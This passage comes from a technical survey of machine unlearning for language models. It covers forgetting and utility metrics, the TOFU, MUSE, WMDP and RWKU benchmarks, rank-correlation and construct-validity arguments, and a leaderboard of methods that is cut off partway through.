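# Do Unlearning Metrics Agree, and Do Method Rankings Hold Across Benchmarks?

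## Unlearning, its metrics and benchmarks, and how agreement is measured

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove chosen knowledge from a trained model while leaving the rest of the model unchanged. Most current work concerns large language models, which learn from more text than anyone can vet and can later repeat parts of it. Unlearning differs from training a model to refuse certain questions, which may leave the knowledge in place.

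Privacy law first motivated unlearning research. The European General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their data erased, and *Unlearning in LLMs* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026) traces the field to the problem of honouring such a request after a model has trained on the data. Copyright disputes added a second motive, and the Harry Potter novels are the usual example. Safety research added a third. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) aims to rid models of knowledge useful for biological and cyber attacks, arguing that a model cannot reveal what it does not know, even to a user who has persuaded it not to refuse.

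These purposes set different standards of success. A novelist may be content once the model stops reciting the novel. A patient whose record was used to train a diagnosis model needs more, because anyone who can tell that the record was in the training data can link the patient to the disease, even if the model never repeats it. When the worry is bioweapons, what the model knows matters far more than which documents taught it. Much of the disagreement between metrics arises because each was developed around one of these purposes.

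### The forget set, the retain set and the retrained reference

The forget set is the data whose influence must be removed, and the retain set is the data on which the model should stay unchanged. The only procedure sure to work is to delete the forget set and retrain from scratch on the remaining data. Early researchers reduced the computation this takes by splitting the training data into shards, each with its own sub-model, so that they only had to retrain the sub-models that had seen the deleted data. Lizzo and Heck judge such schemes impractical for large language models, because even partial retraining takes too much computation and the model has usually been trained before anyone considers sharding. The methods in use are therefore approximate. They adjust the trained model, usually with a short further training run, and the result then has to be tested to see whether the unlearning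 worked.

The natural standard for that check is the model that full retraining would have produced. This is the retrained reference: a model trained the same way but never on the forget set. (Some papers call it the retain model.) Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, write the requirement as

$$m(f_{\text{unlearn}}, D) \approx m(f_{\text{retrain}}, D)$$

for any metric $m$ and any body of text $D$.

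Benchmark designers avoid retraining a model from scratch by adding the knowledge themselves. They take a pretrained model that was not trained on the material, finetune one copy on the forget and retain sets together, and finetune another on the retain set alone. The first copy undergoes unlearning and the second serves as the reference, so "retraining" repeats only the final stage, which takes the least compute. This setup is somewhat less realistic because the model learns the knowledge in one short finetuning run, whereas a real model may have learned it from mentions scattered across its whole training corpus.

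A reference model, retrained without the data to be forgotten, still scores above zero on questions about that data. On Lee and colleagues' questions about news articles, the original model scored 63.9 out of 100 and the reference, which had never read the articles, scored 33.1, presumably because some answers are guessable or share words with whatever the model says. Gradient ascent, the simplest unlearning method, scored 0 on these questions and also on the questions it was supposed to go on answering. Its score on the news articles is the best possible if lower is better, but it counts as over-unlearning if the goal is to match the reference. Every forgetting metric has to be read in one of these two ways, and the choice can reverse a ranking.

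### Forgetting metrics

Below, $q$ is a question, $a$ is its correct answer, and $|a|$ is the answer's length in tokens, the word pieces that a language model reads and writes.

The most direct metric is the answer probability, $P(a \mid q)^{1/|a|}$. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) defines it equivalently as the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities. The root keeps long answers from scoring low merely because they are long. The metric needs no generated text, so it can detect knowledge that the model retains but does not output.

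ROUGE is computed on generated text. The usual variant, ROUGE-L recall, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in the model's answer and the correct answer, then divides its length by the length of the correct answer. For one question in *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark built on invented authors, the correct answer is "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction". A model that gives the same sentence but ends it with "Romance" matches eight of the ten words and scores 0.8, even though it gets the genre wrong. The effect also appears in real scores. Llama-2-7B got 0.364 on the TOFU answers before it was trained on any of the invented authors.

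Exact memorization and extraction strength both go token by token. For exact memorization, the evaluator gives the model the question and the true answer up to each position in turn, and counts how often the model's top choice for the next token is the true one:

$$\text{EM} = \frac{1}{|a|}\sum_{t=1}^{|a|} \mathbf{1}\{\hat{a}_t = a_t\}$$

For extraction strength, the evaluator supplies the question and the first $k$ tokens of the answer, then lets the model continue alone, always taking its most likely token. If $k^*$ is the smallest $k$ from which the model produces the whole remainder correctly,

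$$\text{ES} = 1 - \frac{k^*}{|a|}.$$

Papers differ slightly in how they index $k$. Here, $k$ is the number of tokens supplied, as in *Learning What to Forget* (2026). A score of 1 means the model reproduces the answer from the question alone. *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods* (2024) describes the score as measuring how much information is needed to recover the original output.

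Suppose an answer has ten tokens and the model can complete it only when given at least the first three. Extraction strength is then $1 - 3/10 = 0.7$, but exact memorization could be 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9. The model predicts tokens four to ten correctly, since it can generate them from the first three. It must get token three wrong, because otherwise the first two tokens would have been enough to complete the answer. It could get tokens one and two right or wrong. In general, extraction strength depends only on the position of the last wrong token, while exact memorization depends only on how many tokens are wrong.

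This matters more than it may seem to. Treat the ten words of the Montenegro answer as ten tokens and imagine three models, each of which misses exactly one of them. (The second model, handed "Historical", does go on to "Fiction".)

| What the model writes | Knows the genre? | ROUGE-L recall | Exact memorization | Extraction strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "mainly" for "predominantly" | yes | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
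| "Romance" for "Historical Fiction" | no | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| "Historical Novels" for "Historical Fiction" | yes | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.0 |

Exact memorization gives all three models the same score. Extraction strength separates the first from the second, but it ranks the third model, which knows the genre, below the one that doesn't. *Learning What to Forget* calls this sensitivity to a single late mismatch a pathology. Such accidents partly cancel over hundreds of questions, but agreement between scores does not establish whether what remains measures knowledge or wording, which is a question of construct validity.

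The Truth Ratio tries to get away from wording. Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 write a paraphrase $\tilde{a}$ of each correct answer and five false answers on the same template, and compared their probabilities:

$$R_{\text{truth}} = \frac{\text{average of } P(\hat{a} \mid q)^{1/|\hat{a}|} \text{ over the false answers } \hat{a}}{P(\tilde{a} \mid q)^{1/|\tilde{a}|}}$$

If the model assigns the paraphrase a probability of 0.6 and the false answers an average of 0.2, the ratio is 0.33, and the true answer is still more likely. A ratio near 1 means the true and false answers are about equally likely. The metric can therefore detect a model that has stopped giving the right answer but still assigns it a higher probability than the wrong ones.

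Readers comparing papers need to check what a high Truth Ratio means, because three formulas share the name. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025), a software framework that brings the common metrics and methods together, redefines it as the probability of the correct answer divided by the sum of the probabilities of the correct and incorrect answers. The same model then scores $0.6/0.8 = 0.75$, and a high score indicates knowledge instead of ignorance. The paper also describes TOFU's version as the smaller of the incorrect-to-correct ratio and its inverse, which is highest when the model gives both answers equal probability.

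TOFU's main score, forget quality, is the p-value of a test comparing the unlearned model with a reference model retrained without the forget set. The evaluator computes the Truth Ratio for every forget-set question with each model, then applies a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to the two sets of values. The test measures the largest vertical gap between the two cumulative distributions, and the p-value is the chance of a gap at least that large if both sets came from the same distribution. By the usual convention, a p-value above 0.05 means the test does not distinguish the unlearned model from the reference. On TOFU's smallest forget set, none of the four methods that Maini and colleagues tried exceeded 0.05, even with ten passes over the data.

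A p-value is an awkward score because it depends on the number of questions as well as the size of the gap. TOFU's forget sets hold 40, 200 or 400 questions. A gap of 0.2 gives a p-value of about 0.4 with 40 questions and about 0.0000002 with 400. Forget quality can order methods within one forget set, but its values can't be compared across forget sets of different sizes.

Membership inference asks whether an outsider could tell that a text was in the training data. Models tend to find text they have trained on less surprising, so the simplest test, LOSS, looks at the model's average loss on the text, where loss is the penalty for giving the true next token a low probability. The Zlib test adjusts the loss for how far the text compresses, Min-K% looks only at the least likely tokens, and Min-K%++ does the same after normalising their scores. The evaluator runs the test on the forget set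 and on comparable text that the model never saw, and summarises the result as an AUC (area under the curve). In Lee and colleagues' set-up this amounts to the chance that a random forget-set text looks less familiar to the model than a random unseen one. At 0.5 the two are indistinguishable. Their score then sets the result against the reference:

$$\text{PrivLeak} = \frac{\text{AUC}(f_{\text{unlearn}}) - \text{AUC}(f_{\text{retrain}})}{\text{AUC}(f_{\text{retrain}})}$$

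On the news articles, the reference model had an AUC of 0.47 and the original model had one near 0, which gives a PrivLeak of almost −100%. Gradient ascent on the forget set combined with training on the retain set scored +108%, meaning the model now assigned the forgotten articles lower likelihood than articles it had never been trained on. This is also a leak, because an outsider can detect the unusually low likelihood. Dorna and colleagues note that these scores often assume a matched set of unseen text or a retrained reference model, and that neither may be available outside a benchmark.

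Multiple-choice accuracy is much cruder. The evaluator gives the model questions with four options, takes the letter from A to D that the model gives the highest probability as its answer, and reports the percentage of correct answers. Random guessing scores 25% on average, so that is the usual target for a thoroughly unlearned model.

### Utility metrics

A model that outputs gibberish has forgotten everything, so each forgetting metric needs a partner. TOFU's is model utility. It combines three scores (answer probability, ROUGE and a rescaled Truth Ratio) on three sets of questions (the retained invented authors, real authors and general facts about the world) into a harmonic mean of nine numbers:

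$$\text{MU} = \frac{9}{\sum_{i=1}^{9} 1/x_i}$$

A single low score sharply lowers the harmonic mean. With eight scores at 0.9 and one at 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.81 and the harmonic mean is 0.48. Maini and colleagues chose the harmonic mean so that the average would not hide one ruined ability. Elsewhere, evaluators mostly use standard tests of general ability, especially MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects.

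### Four benchmarks

| Benchmark | What the model has to forget | Forgetting metrics | Utility metrics | Retrained reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU | 2, 10 or 20 of 200 invented authors | Forget quality, probability, ROUGE | Model utility | Yes |
| MUSE | BBC news articles, or the Harry Potter novels | ROUGE on continued passages and on answers; PrivLeak | ROUGE on retain-set questions | Yes |
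| WMDP | Knowledge useful for biological and cyber attacks | Four-choice accuracy | MMLU; MT-Bench (conversation) | No |
| RWKU | Facts about 200 famous people | ROUGE-L recall on three types of question; membership inference | Questions on neighbouring facts; MMLU and four other tests | No |

TOFU uses fictional authors, so a model can only have learned about them from the finetuning data, which contains 20 questions and answers per author. MUSE uses real text, but pairs it with models that were not pretrained on it. Its news articles date from after August 2023, and its news model, Llama 2 7B, came out earlier. For the novels, it uses a model whose pretraining data did not contain them. MUSE also tests two kinds of memorization. The test for verbatim memorization gives the model the opening of a passage and scores the continuation against the original, and the test for knowledge memorization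 asks questions about the content.

WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. Li and colleagues count 4,157 expert-written questions, while Dorna and colleagues count 3,668. A third group of questions, on chemistry, is used only for measurement because the designers doubted that unlearning chemistry was worth the damage to general ability. Unlearning methods train on biology papers and documents from the code-hosting site GitHub, not on the questions themselves, and the designers hope that the forgetting generalises. Their own method lowered the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr from 65.5% to 29.3% on the biology questions and from 58.5% to 57.0% on MMLU. They caution that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but one with a high score may still be unable to combine the facts it knows. Reporting accuracy on the questions alongside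 MMLU remains standard, and *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) does so.

*RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) is the only one of the four benchmarks that supplies no text to unlearn from. The unlearning method is given a name, such as Stephen King, and the original model. In practice, the model first generates passages about the person, and the method then trains on those. The 13,131 test questions include fill-in-the-blank questions, plain questions and adversarial prompts (role play, hints, other languages). Another 11,379 questions test neighbouring facts, which the model should retain. For example, it should no longer be able to name the author of *The Shining*, but should still be able to name the actor who plays Jack Torrance in the film.

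WMDP and RWKU have no retrained reference model because they use ordinary released models, whose makers never trained a second version without the data to be forgotten, such as biology papers for WMDP or text about Stephen King for RWKU. *SHRED* (Hu, Rostami and colleagues, 2026) lists retrained models for TOFU and MUSE but none for RWKU. Without a reference, nobody can compute forget quality or PrivLeak on WMDP or RWKU as they stand. RWKU's membership test instead compares texts about the target with unrelated ones. For the remaining scores on both benchmarks, lower is better, so they cannot detect over-unlearning.

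### The recurring methods

Most comparisons use the same few unlearning methods. Nearly all of these methods train on a sum of two loss terms, one to damage performance on the forget set and one to preserve it on the retain set, and they differ mainly in the first term.

- Gradient ascent runs ordinary training in reverse on the forget set, so that the loss there goes up. It has no retain term.
- GradDiff (gradient difference) adds ordinary training on the retain set.
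- KL pairs gradient ascent with a penalty, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, for drifting from the original model's predictions on the retain set.
- NPO, from *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024), treats forget-set answers as examples of what not to say and lowers their probability relative to the original model, which is meant to prevent the collapse that gradient ascent tends to cause.
- SimNPO, from *Simplicity Prevails* (2024), drops the comparison with the original model and adjusts for answer length.
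- RMU pushes the model's internal activations on forget-set text towards a random direction. It goes back to the WMDP paper, whose text also describes a relative called CUT that steers them towards those of a "novice".
- UNDIAL, from *UNDIAL* (2024), trains the model to imitate its own predictions with the score of the unwanted token turned down.
- AltPO, from *Alternate Preference Optimization for Unlearning Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2024), trains it to prefer plausible made-up answers.
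- IdkNLL and IdkDPO train it to say "I don't know", the first by plain finetuning and the second by preference training against the true answer.

### Comparing two rankings

Two metrics with different scales can still agree on which methods did best. Rank correlation measures this agreement by comparing only the order of the methods, not their scores. It ranges from −1 (opposite orders) to +1 (the same order). Higher scores must first be made to mean better on both metrics or worse on both. Mixing up the two directions of the Truth Ratio, for example, would turn +1 into −1.

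Kendall's tau goes through all pairs of methods. With $n$ methods there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs. If the two rankings put $C$ pairs in the same order and $D$ pairs in opposite orders,

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

Spearman's rho looks at how far each method moves. If $d_i$ is the difference between method $i$'s two ranks, and there are no ties,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

For an example, take four methods that Lee and colleagues ran on the news articles, with lower scores counted as better forgetting.

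| Method | Continued passages | Rank | Questions | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO with retain-set training | 1.2 | 1 | 54.6 | 4 |
| GradDiff | 4.9 | 2 | 31.0 | 1 |
| NPO with KL penalty | 26.9 | 3 | 49.0 | 2 |
| KL | 27.4 | 4 | 50.2 | 3 |

Of the six pairs, the three that include the top row reverse order and the other three keep theirs, so $\tau = (3-3)/6 = 0$. The rank differences are 3, 1, 1 and 1, and their squares sum to 12, so $\rho = 1 - 72/60 = -0.2$. Spearman's $\rho$ is lower because squaring gives one large rank difference more weight than several small ones.

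Tau is 0 here even though the two metrics rank three of the methods in the same order, because one other method ranks first on one metric and last on the other. Tau also gives every pair equal weight, however small the difference in scores. In the last two rows, NPO with a KL penalty beats KL by 0.5 points on one metric and 1.2 on the other. If a rerun swapped the two on one of the metrics, tau would fall to −0.33. Exact ties are also common, since several methods drive scores to 0, and a variant called tau-b corrects for them.

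High values from so few methods are just as unreliable. Four methods have $4 \times 3 \times 2 \times 1 = 24$ possible orders, so a metric that ranked them at random would match another metric perfectly one time in 24. It would reach a tau of 0.67 or more, with at most one pair of methods out of order, one time in six. Dorna and colleagues test 12 metrics, which makes 66 pairs. If all 12 ranked four methods at random, an average of 2.75 pairs of metrics would agree perfectly.

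The MUSE and OpenUnlearning comparisons each cover eight methods. Eight methods can be ordered in 40,320 ways, and chance produces a tau of 0.57 or more only about 3% of the time. This makes them a far better test of agreement than rankings of fewer methods, but the test is weaker than the count suggests because some of the methods are related. GradDiff and KL both use gradient ascent, each with a different safeguard, and NPO was first developed to fix problems with gradient ascent. When related methods rank next to each other in both comparisons, the second ranking adds less evidence of agreement than it would if the methods were unrelated.

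## What agreement between metrics can and cannot prove

Two metrics can have a high rank correlation even if neither measures forgetting. Psychologists faced the same problem decades earlier with tests of anxiety and intelligence, traits that nobody could observe directly. Two tests of the same trait often ranked people differently.

### Constructs and construct validity

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, called such a trait a construct, an attribute that researchers postulate and expect to show up in test scores. Construct validity becomes an issue when no single observation can define the attribute. A school that wants to replace dictation with a multiple-choice spelling test can compare scores on the two. Anxiety has no such standard to compare against, so the evidence has to be indirect. Researchers use theory to predict what an anxiety test should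 and shouldn't correlate with, then check the predictions.

In Cronbach and Meehl's example, scores on a test correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. That correlation would fit a test of either anxiety or academic ambition. Further results favor anxiety, because the scores correlate 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and hardly at all with career aims, which should correlate with a test of ambition.

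Forgetting is a construct in this sense. ROUGE and multiple-choice accuracy are easy to compute, but a low score can have causes other than forgetting. For example, the model may have learned to refuse or lost the ability to write coherent sentences.

Designers of language model benchmarks often neglect this kind of evidence. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to, and 35.2% compared it with other benchmarks of similar abilities. Of the papers that defined their target, 47.8% used a contested definition, and the definition of "forgetting" is surely contested too. The percentages are rough, since pairs of reviewers who coded the same 46 papers agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

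### Convergent and discriminant validity

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, turned the idea into a procedure. Scores have convergent validity if different methods of measuring the same property give correlated results. They have discriminant validity if scores for different properties correlate no more than the properties themselves do. Both are necessary because every score depends partly on the method. A written history exam measures both knowledge of history and skill at written exams, so its scores will correlate somewhat with scores on written exams in other subjects.

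Separating the two influences requires measuring at least two properties, each in at least two ways. In the invented example below, twenty unlearned models answer questions about the forget set and the retain set, once in writing and once by multiple choice. Higher scores mean more correct answers, so low forget-set scores suggest forgetting and high retain-set scores suggest utility. The last two columns show the correlations from two imaginary studies.

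| Pair of scores | Same property? | Same format? | Study A | Study B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget set written, forget set multiple-choice | yes | no | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Retain set written, retain set multiple-choice | yes | no | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Forget set written, retain set written | no | yes | 0.35 | 0.80 |
| Forget set multiple-choice, retain set multiple-choice | no | yes | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| Forget set written, retain set multiple-choice | no | no | 0.15 | 0.35 |
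| Forget set multiple-choice, retain set written | no | no | 0.20 | 0.30 |

In Study A, the scores that share a property correlate most, as one would hope. In Study B, a model's written score on the forget set correlates more strongly with its written score on other material than with its multiple-choice score on the same facts. The 0.40 correlation between the two forgetting scores is therefore hard to read as moderate agreement. Written scores in Study B probably reflect how fluent each model still is after unlearning more than what it has forgotten.

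Metrics of different properties can correlate somewhat and still have discriminant validity. An unlearning method that changes the model more tends to lower both forget-set and retain-set scores, so some of the correlation is real. Study B fails the discriminant validity test because its metrics correlate more when they share a format than when they measure the same property.

Campbell and Fiske found this pattern in most of the published data they examined. In one study from 1934, schoolchildren rated their peers and also took a word-association test. Peer ratings of courtesy correlated 0.74 with peer ratings of honesty, but only 0.13 with the association test's measure of courtesy.

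This also happens in machine learning. *Evaluation Metrics* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared automatic metrics with expert ratings of summaries from 17 models. One metric was G-Eval, which uses a language model to grade text. When GPT-4 graded coherence, its scores had a Kendall's tau of 0.65 with the experts' coherence ratings, but 0.75 with each of their fluency and relevance ratings. A researcher who had looked only at the 0.65 would have concluded that the metric was a decent measure of coherence. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) calls for the same two kinds of evidence for benchmarks. If several mathematics benchmarks all measure mathematical reasoning, their scores should converge, and the pattern of correlations should also separate that ability from others.

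### From disagreement to invalidity

When two forgetting metrics rank the same models differently, it is tempting to conclude that one of them is broken. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. Metrics A and B both measure forgetting.
2. Valid metrics of one property put the same models in the same order.
3. A and B put these models in different orders.
4. So at least one of them is not a valid measure of forgetting.

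The third premise is just the data. The second is false as it stands, because it holds only if the models differ enough and the scores contain little random error. These two conditions are connected. Classical test theory defines the reliability of a score as

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_E^2},$$

where $\sigma_T$ is the spread of the true values across models and $\sigma_E$ is the typical size of the random error. The correlation between two metrics can't be expected to exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities, as long as their errors are independent.

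Suppose two valid metrics have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the methods' true values have a standard deviation of 10. Both reliabilities are $100/125 = 0.8$, so the metrics should correlate at 0.8. For normally distributed scores, that corresponds to a Kendall's tau of about 0.59. If we keep only the best methods, whose true values have a standard deviation of 2.5, the reliabilities fall to $6.25/31.25 = 0.2$ and the expected tau to about 0.13, although the metrics haven't changed. The true values of well-tuned methods on a leaderboard may well have a similarly narrow spread.

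Xiao and colleagues suggest estimating a metric's error by scoring the same outputs twice and by checking how much a model's score depends on which test items are included. For METEOR, a metric based on word overlap, the second check gave a reliability of 0.966 over 100 news articles. The scores had a standard deviation of 0.38 across models, so the error was $0.38 \times \sqrt{1-0.966} \approx 0.07$. Xiao and colleagues advise against reading much into differences smaller than this. Since a difference between two models includes the error of both, 0.10 would be a more careful threshold.

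Bean and colleagues found that only 16.0% of benchmark papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty. Unlearning benchmarks need them because some of their forget sets are small. If a model correctly answers half of the 40 questions in TOFU's smallest forget set, the standard error is about 8 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for a set of 400. Randomness in the unlearning run affects the saved model, so it can't explain why two metrics disagree when both score that same model, but it can explain why rankings differ between two papers that each ran the methods afresh.

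In the schoolchildren's data, the peer ratings of courtesy had a reliability of 0.82 and the association test only 0.28. Even if both had measured courtesy perfectly apart from random error, their expected correlation would have been at most $\sqrt{0.82 \times 0.28} \approx 0.48$. The observed correlation was far lower, at 0.13, so random error probably explains only part of the disagreement.

If noise and lack of variation don't explain why metrics disagree, then either a metric is invalid or the first premise is false and the metrics measure different things. Correlation alone can't show which. Cronbach and Meehl point out that when two tests of a construct don't correlate as expected, either test or the construct itself may be at fault, and one remedy is to split the construct in two. The older metric isn't necessarily more valid, either. For example, people first checked thermometers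 against their sense of hot and cold, but later came to trust the thermometers more.

A dispute over criminal justice software illustrates the second explanation. Some US courts use COMPAS to score how likely defendants are to reoffend. Journalists found that it wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants. Its maker replied that a high-risk rating meant the same probability of reoffending for both groups. They could both be right, and researchers proved that a system like COMPAS cannot meet both standards when the groups reoffend at different rates. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) argues that the two sides treated this as a disagreement about how to measure fairness when they disagreed about what fairness is, which further measurement could not have settled.

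### Why agreement is not proof

COMPAS also illustrates the opposite error. It counts a new arrest as reoffending, so it misses crimes that lead to no arrest and includes false arrests. Its scores would probably correlate with those of other systems that rely on arrests, but Jacobs and Wallach warn that this agreement would give a false sense of security.

Forgetting metrics can share a flaw in the same way. For example, a model that has learned to open with a refusal might give the first token of a ten-token answer a probability of 0.001 but, once it has that token, give each of the other nine a probability of 0.9. If the refusal has no words in common with the answer, ROUGE is 0, and a human grader would also find no correct answer. The two agree because both assess only the model's direct reply. Answer probability is still $(0.001 \times 0.9^9)^{1/10} \approx 0.46$, and extraction strength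 is 0.9, since the model can produce the rest of the answer once it is given the first token. These two metrics can also miss retained knowledge, because further training could lower the probability of every token in the answer while leaving the fact recoverable from the model's internal activations.

Broken models create agreement too. Suppose two metrics are unrelated on five working models, ordering five of the ten pairs alike and five oppositely. Now add three models that unlearning has reduced to gibberish. Both metrics rate all three as having forgotten more than any working model, which adds 15 pairs in agreement. Among the three broken models, say that two pairs agree and one does not. Then

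$$\tau = \frac{22 - 6}{28} \approx 0.57,$$

which chance alone would rarely produce. Among the five models anyone might want to use, tau is still 0. Including utility scores in the comparison would expose the problem, because the forget-set scores would fall together with the retain-set scores.

Agreement between metrics is stronger evidence of validity when the metrics are more different. Campbell and Fiske place reliability and validity on a single scale, with agreement between very similar methods showing reliability and agreement between very different methods showing validity. Exact memorization and extraction strength both compare the model's token predictions with the same reference answers, so a high correlation between them is closer to evidence of reliability. If they use the same 40 questions, chance in which questions were chosen also affects both metrics.

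Experiments can provide better evidence than correlations. Cronbach and Meehl recommend deliberately changing the attribute a test is meant to measure and seeing whether the scores change. Psychologists can do this only within limits, but unlearning researchers can train one model with a set of facts and another without them, then check whether a metric gives the two models different scores.

### Four properties called forgetting

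Before blaming a metric, then, it helps to know which property it was supposed to measure. The literature uses "forgetting" for at least four.

One is matching a retrained reference. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that the term "machine unlearning" should mean this and nothing else. Training involves chance, so retraining without the forget set could produce any of a range of models. They therefore define approximate unlearning by comparing distributions:

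$$\text{Dist}\big(\mathcal{L}(\Theta'), \mathcal{L}(\Theta_R)\big) \le t,$$

where $\Theta'$ is the unlearned model, $\Theta_R$ is the retrained one, $\mathcal{L}$ is the distribution of models each procedure produces, and $t$ is a tolerance. The definition leaves the choice of distance open. TOFU's forget quality and MUSE's PrivLeak use different ones, so they could rank methods differently without either being wrong. There is also some choice in the reference itself. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026) declines to treat it as a gold standard, because it depends on one training recipe and because the retain set may contain information related to the forget set.

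Suppressing an answer is a weaker property than removing the underlying information, and it is much easier to test. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* describes accuracy on forget-set questions as a measure of answer suppression, which does not show that the information is gone.

Showing that a model lacks the knowledge internally requires looking inside it. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) studies classifiers that are supposed to forget whole classes. It scores each model by its outputs and by a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal features. If the probe can still recognise a forgotten class, the features still distinguish it. That need not mean the model remembers the class, since features learned from other classes might distinguish it just as well. The probe's result should therefore be compared with the result of the same test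 on a model that never saw the class.

*Open-MMUnlearning* (2026), a framework for models that handle both images and text, tests resistance to recovery by checking whether the first test's verdict changes after quantization (storing the model's weights at lower precision) or relearning. It treats this as separate from whether a metric detects the knowledge in the first place.

The four properties come apart in ordinary cases:

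| Model | Matches the reference | Gives no correct answer | Lacks the knowledge | Resists recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to refuse | No | Yes | No | Probably not |
| Retrained, but the fact is also in the retain set | Yes | No | No | No |
| Retrained, and the fact appears nowhere else | Yes | Yes, apart from guesses | Yes | No, if someone trains it on the forget set |
| Hardened against further training | No | Yes | Perhaps not | Yes |

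The third row matters for relearning tests because any model can learn a fact from data that contains it. Recovery therefore shows leftover knowledge only if the unlearned model recovers faster or further than the reference does. The hardened model in the last row resists recovery more than the reference does, so it doesn't match the reference.

### What the benchmarks measure, and the case for suppression

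Yoon and colleagues sort the main benchmarks along these lines. TOFU's forget quality tests for a match with the reference, although several later papers used TOFU without the reference and counted failure to reproduce the answer as success. MUSE is mixed, because its PrivLeak metric uses the reference while its two ROUGE scores treat lower as better. RWKU measures how robustly a model withholds facts under varied questioning, and WMDP measures whether a hazardous capability has declined, so neither measures machine unlearning by their definition. They also don't class most of the standard methods as unlearning. They class gradient ascent and NPO as suppression, RMU as obfuscation, and training to say "I don't know" as refusal.

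This classification weakens many arguments based on disagreement between metrics. If a method does well on WMDP and badly on TOFU's forget quality, the first premise fails because the two scores measure different properties, and neither benchmark is at fault. The argument still has force when both scores measure the same property, such as whether a model will reveal the same facts about Stephen King.

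The retraining standard also covers effects that questions about the forget set miss. Yoon and colleagues imagine a developer who trains a model on another AI's mathematical solutions without permission and later has to remove their influence. A model that refuses those particular problems would pass the usual tests while keeping the skill it gained from the solutions. Detecting this requires testing the model on new problems and comparing it with the reference. The unlearned model should keep the skill if the reference has it and lose it otherwise.

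For hazardous knowledge, though, the retrained reference can be the wrong target. Suppose a developer removes a collection of dangerous biology papers and retrains. The new model may still be able to explain the methods in those papers if textbooks and other papers in the remaining data cover them. An unlearned model that matched this reference would fully succeed at data deletion but fail as a safety measure. A developer who wants the model to be unable to help with an attack therefore has good reason to push its score below the reference, even though that would count as over-unlearning on TOFU. Suppressing hazardous knowledge also doesn't require the original training data or a retrained model.

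Yoon and colleagues accept that suppression is valuable and often sufficient. They object to giving it the same name as deletion, because readers then take a low score as evidence of a guarantee that nobody tested. They would accept "unlearning" as an umbrella term with qualifiers such as "data unlearning" and "behavior unlearning", provided each had its own standard of evidence. That seems the more practical proposal, because the broad usage is already established.

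Suppression, unlike deletion, requires someone to decide where the hazard ends. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model that should not help with bombs must lose only step-by-step instructions or much of chemistry as well. Two benchmarks could draw that line differently and therefore rank methods differently. The evidence required also depends on how people can access the model. If they can only use it through a company's interface, it may be enough that no form of questioning gets the answer out. If the weights are public, anyone can train the model further, and that training must not recover the answer either. Low accuracy on four-choice questions is limited evidence that a model meets the first requirement, because it covers only one form of questioning, and almost no evidence that it meets the second.

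## The same unlearned models ranked under different scoring rules

When two papers rank unlearning methods differently, they have usually also trained different models with different settings, so it is hard to tell what caused the disagreement. Scoring the same models in two ways removes the differences in training. Dorna and colleagues made this much easier with OpenUnlearning. Before it, researchers mostly tested a new method on one benchmark with their own code. UNDIAL had no implementation for TOFU, MUSE or WMDP, RMU was implemented only for WMDP, and NPO had different formulations for TOFU and MUSE. OpenUnlearning runs all these methods through the same code. The preprint covered nine methods, and Dorna and colleagues count 13 in the published version.

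### Eight methods on two leaderboards

The main comparison covers eight methods on TOFU with Llama-3.2-1B, a small model with about a billion parameters. Each unlearned model gets three scores from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

- The memorization score is the harmonic mean of four numbers: one minus extraction strength, one minus exact memorization, one minus the probability of a paraphrased answer, and one minus the Truth Ratio. Despite its name, a high score means that little knowledge remains.
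- The privacy score combines four membership inference tests (LOSS, Zlib, Min-K% and Min-K%++). On each test, a model scores well if its result is close to that of the retrained reference.
- The utility score combines TOFU's model utility with the fluency of the model's answers to forget-set questions, as judged by a classifier that detects gibberish. Both are relative to the original model, which therefore scores 1.

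The main leaderboard ranks the unlearned models by the harmonic mean of all three scores, following the ranking procedure of a 2025 unlearning competition. An appendix ranks the same models by the harmonic mean of only two scores, leaving out privacy.

| Method | Memorization | Privacy | Utility | With privacy (rank) | Without privacy (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 (1) | 0.49 (6) |
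| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 (2) | 0.53 (5) |
| UNDIAL | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.42 (3) | 0.40 (7) |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.15 (4=) | 0.76 (2) |
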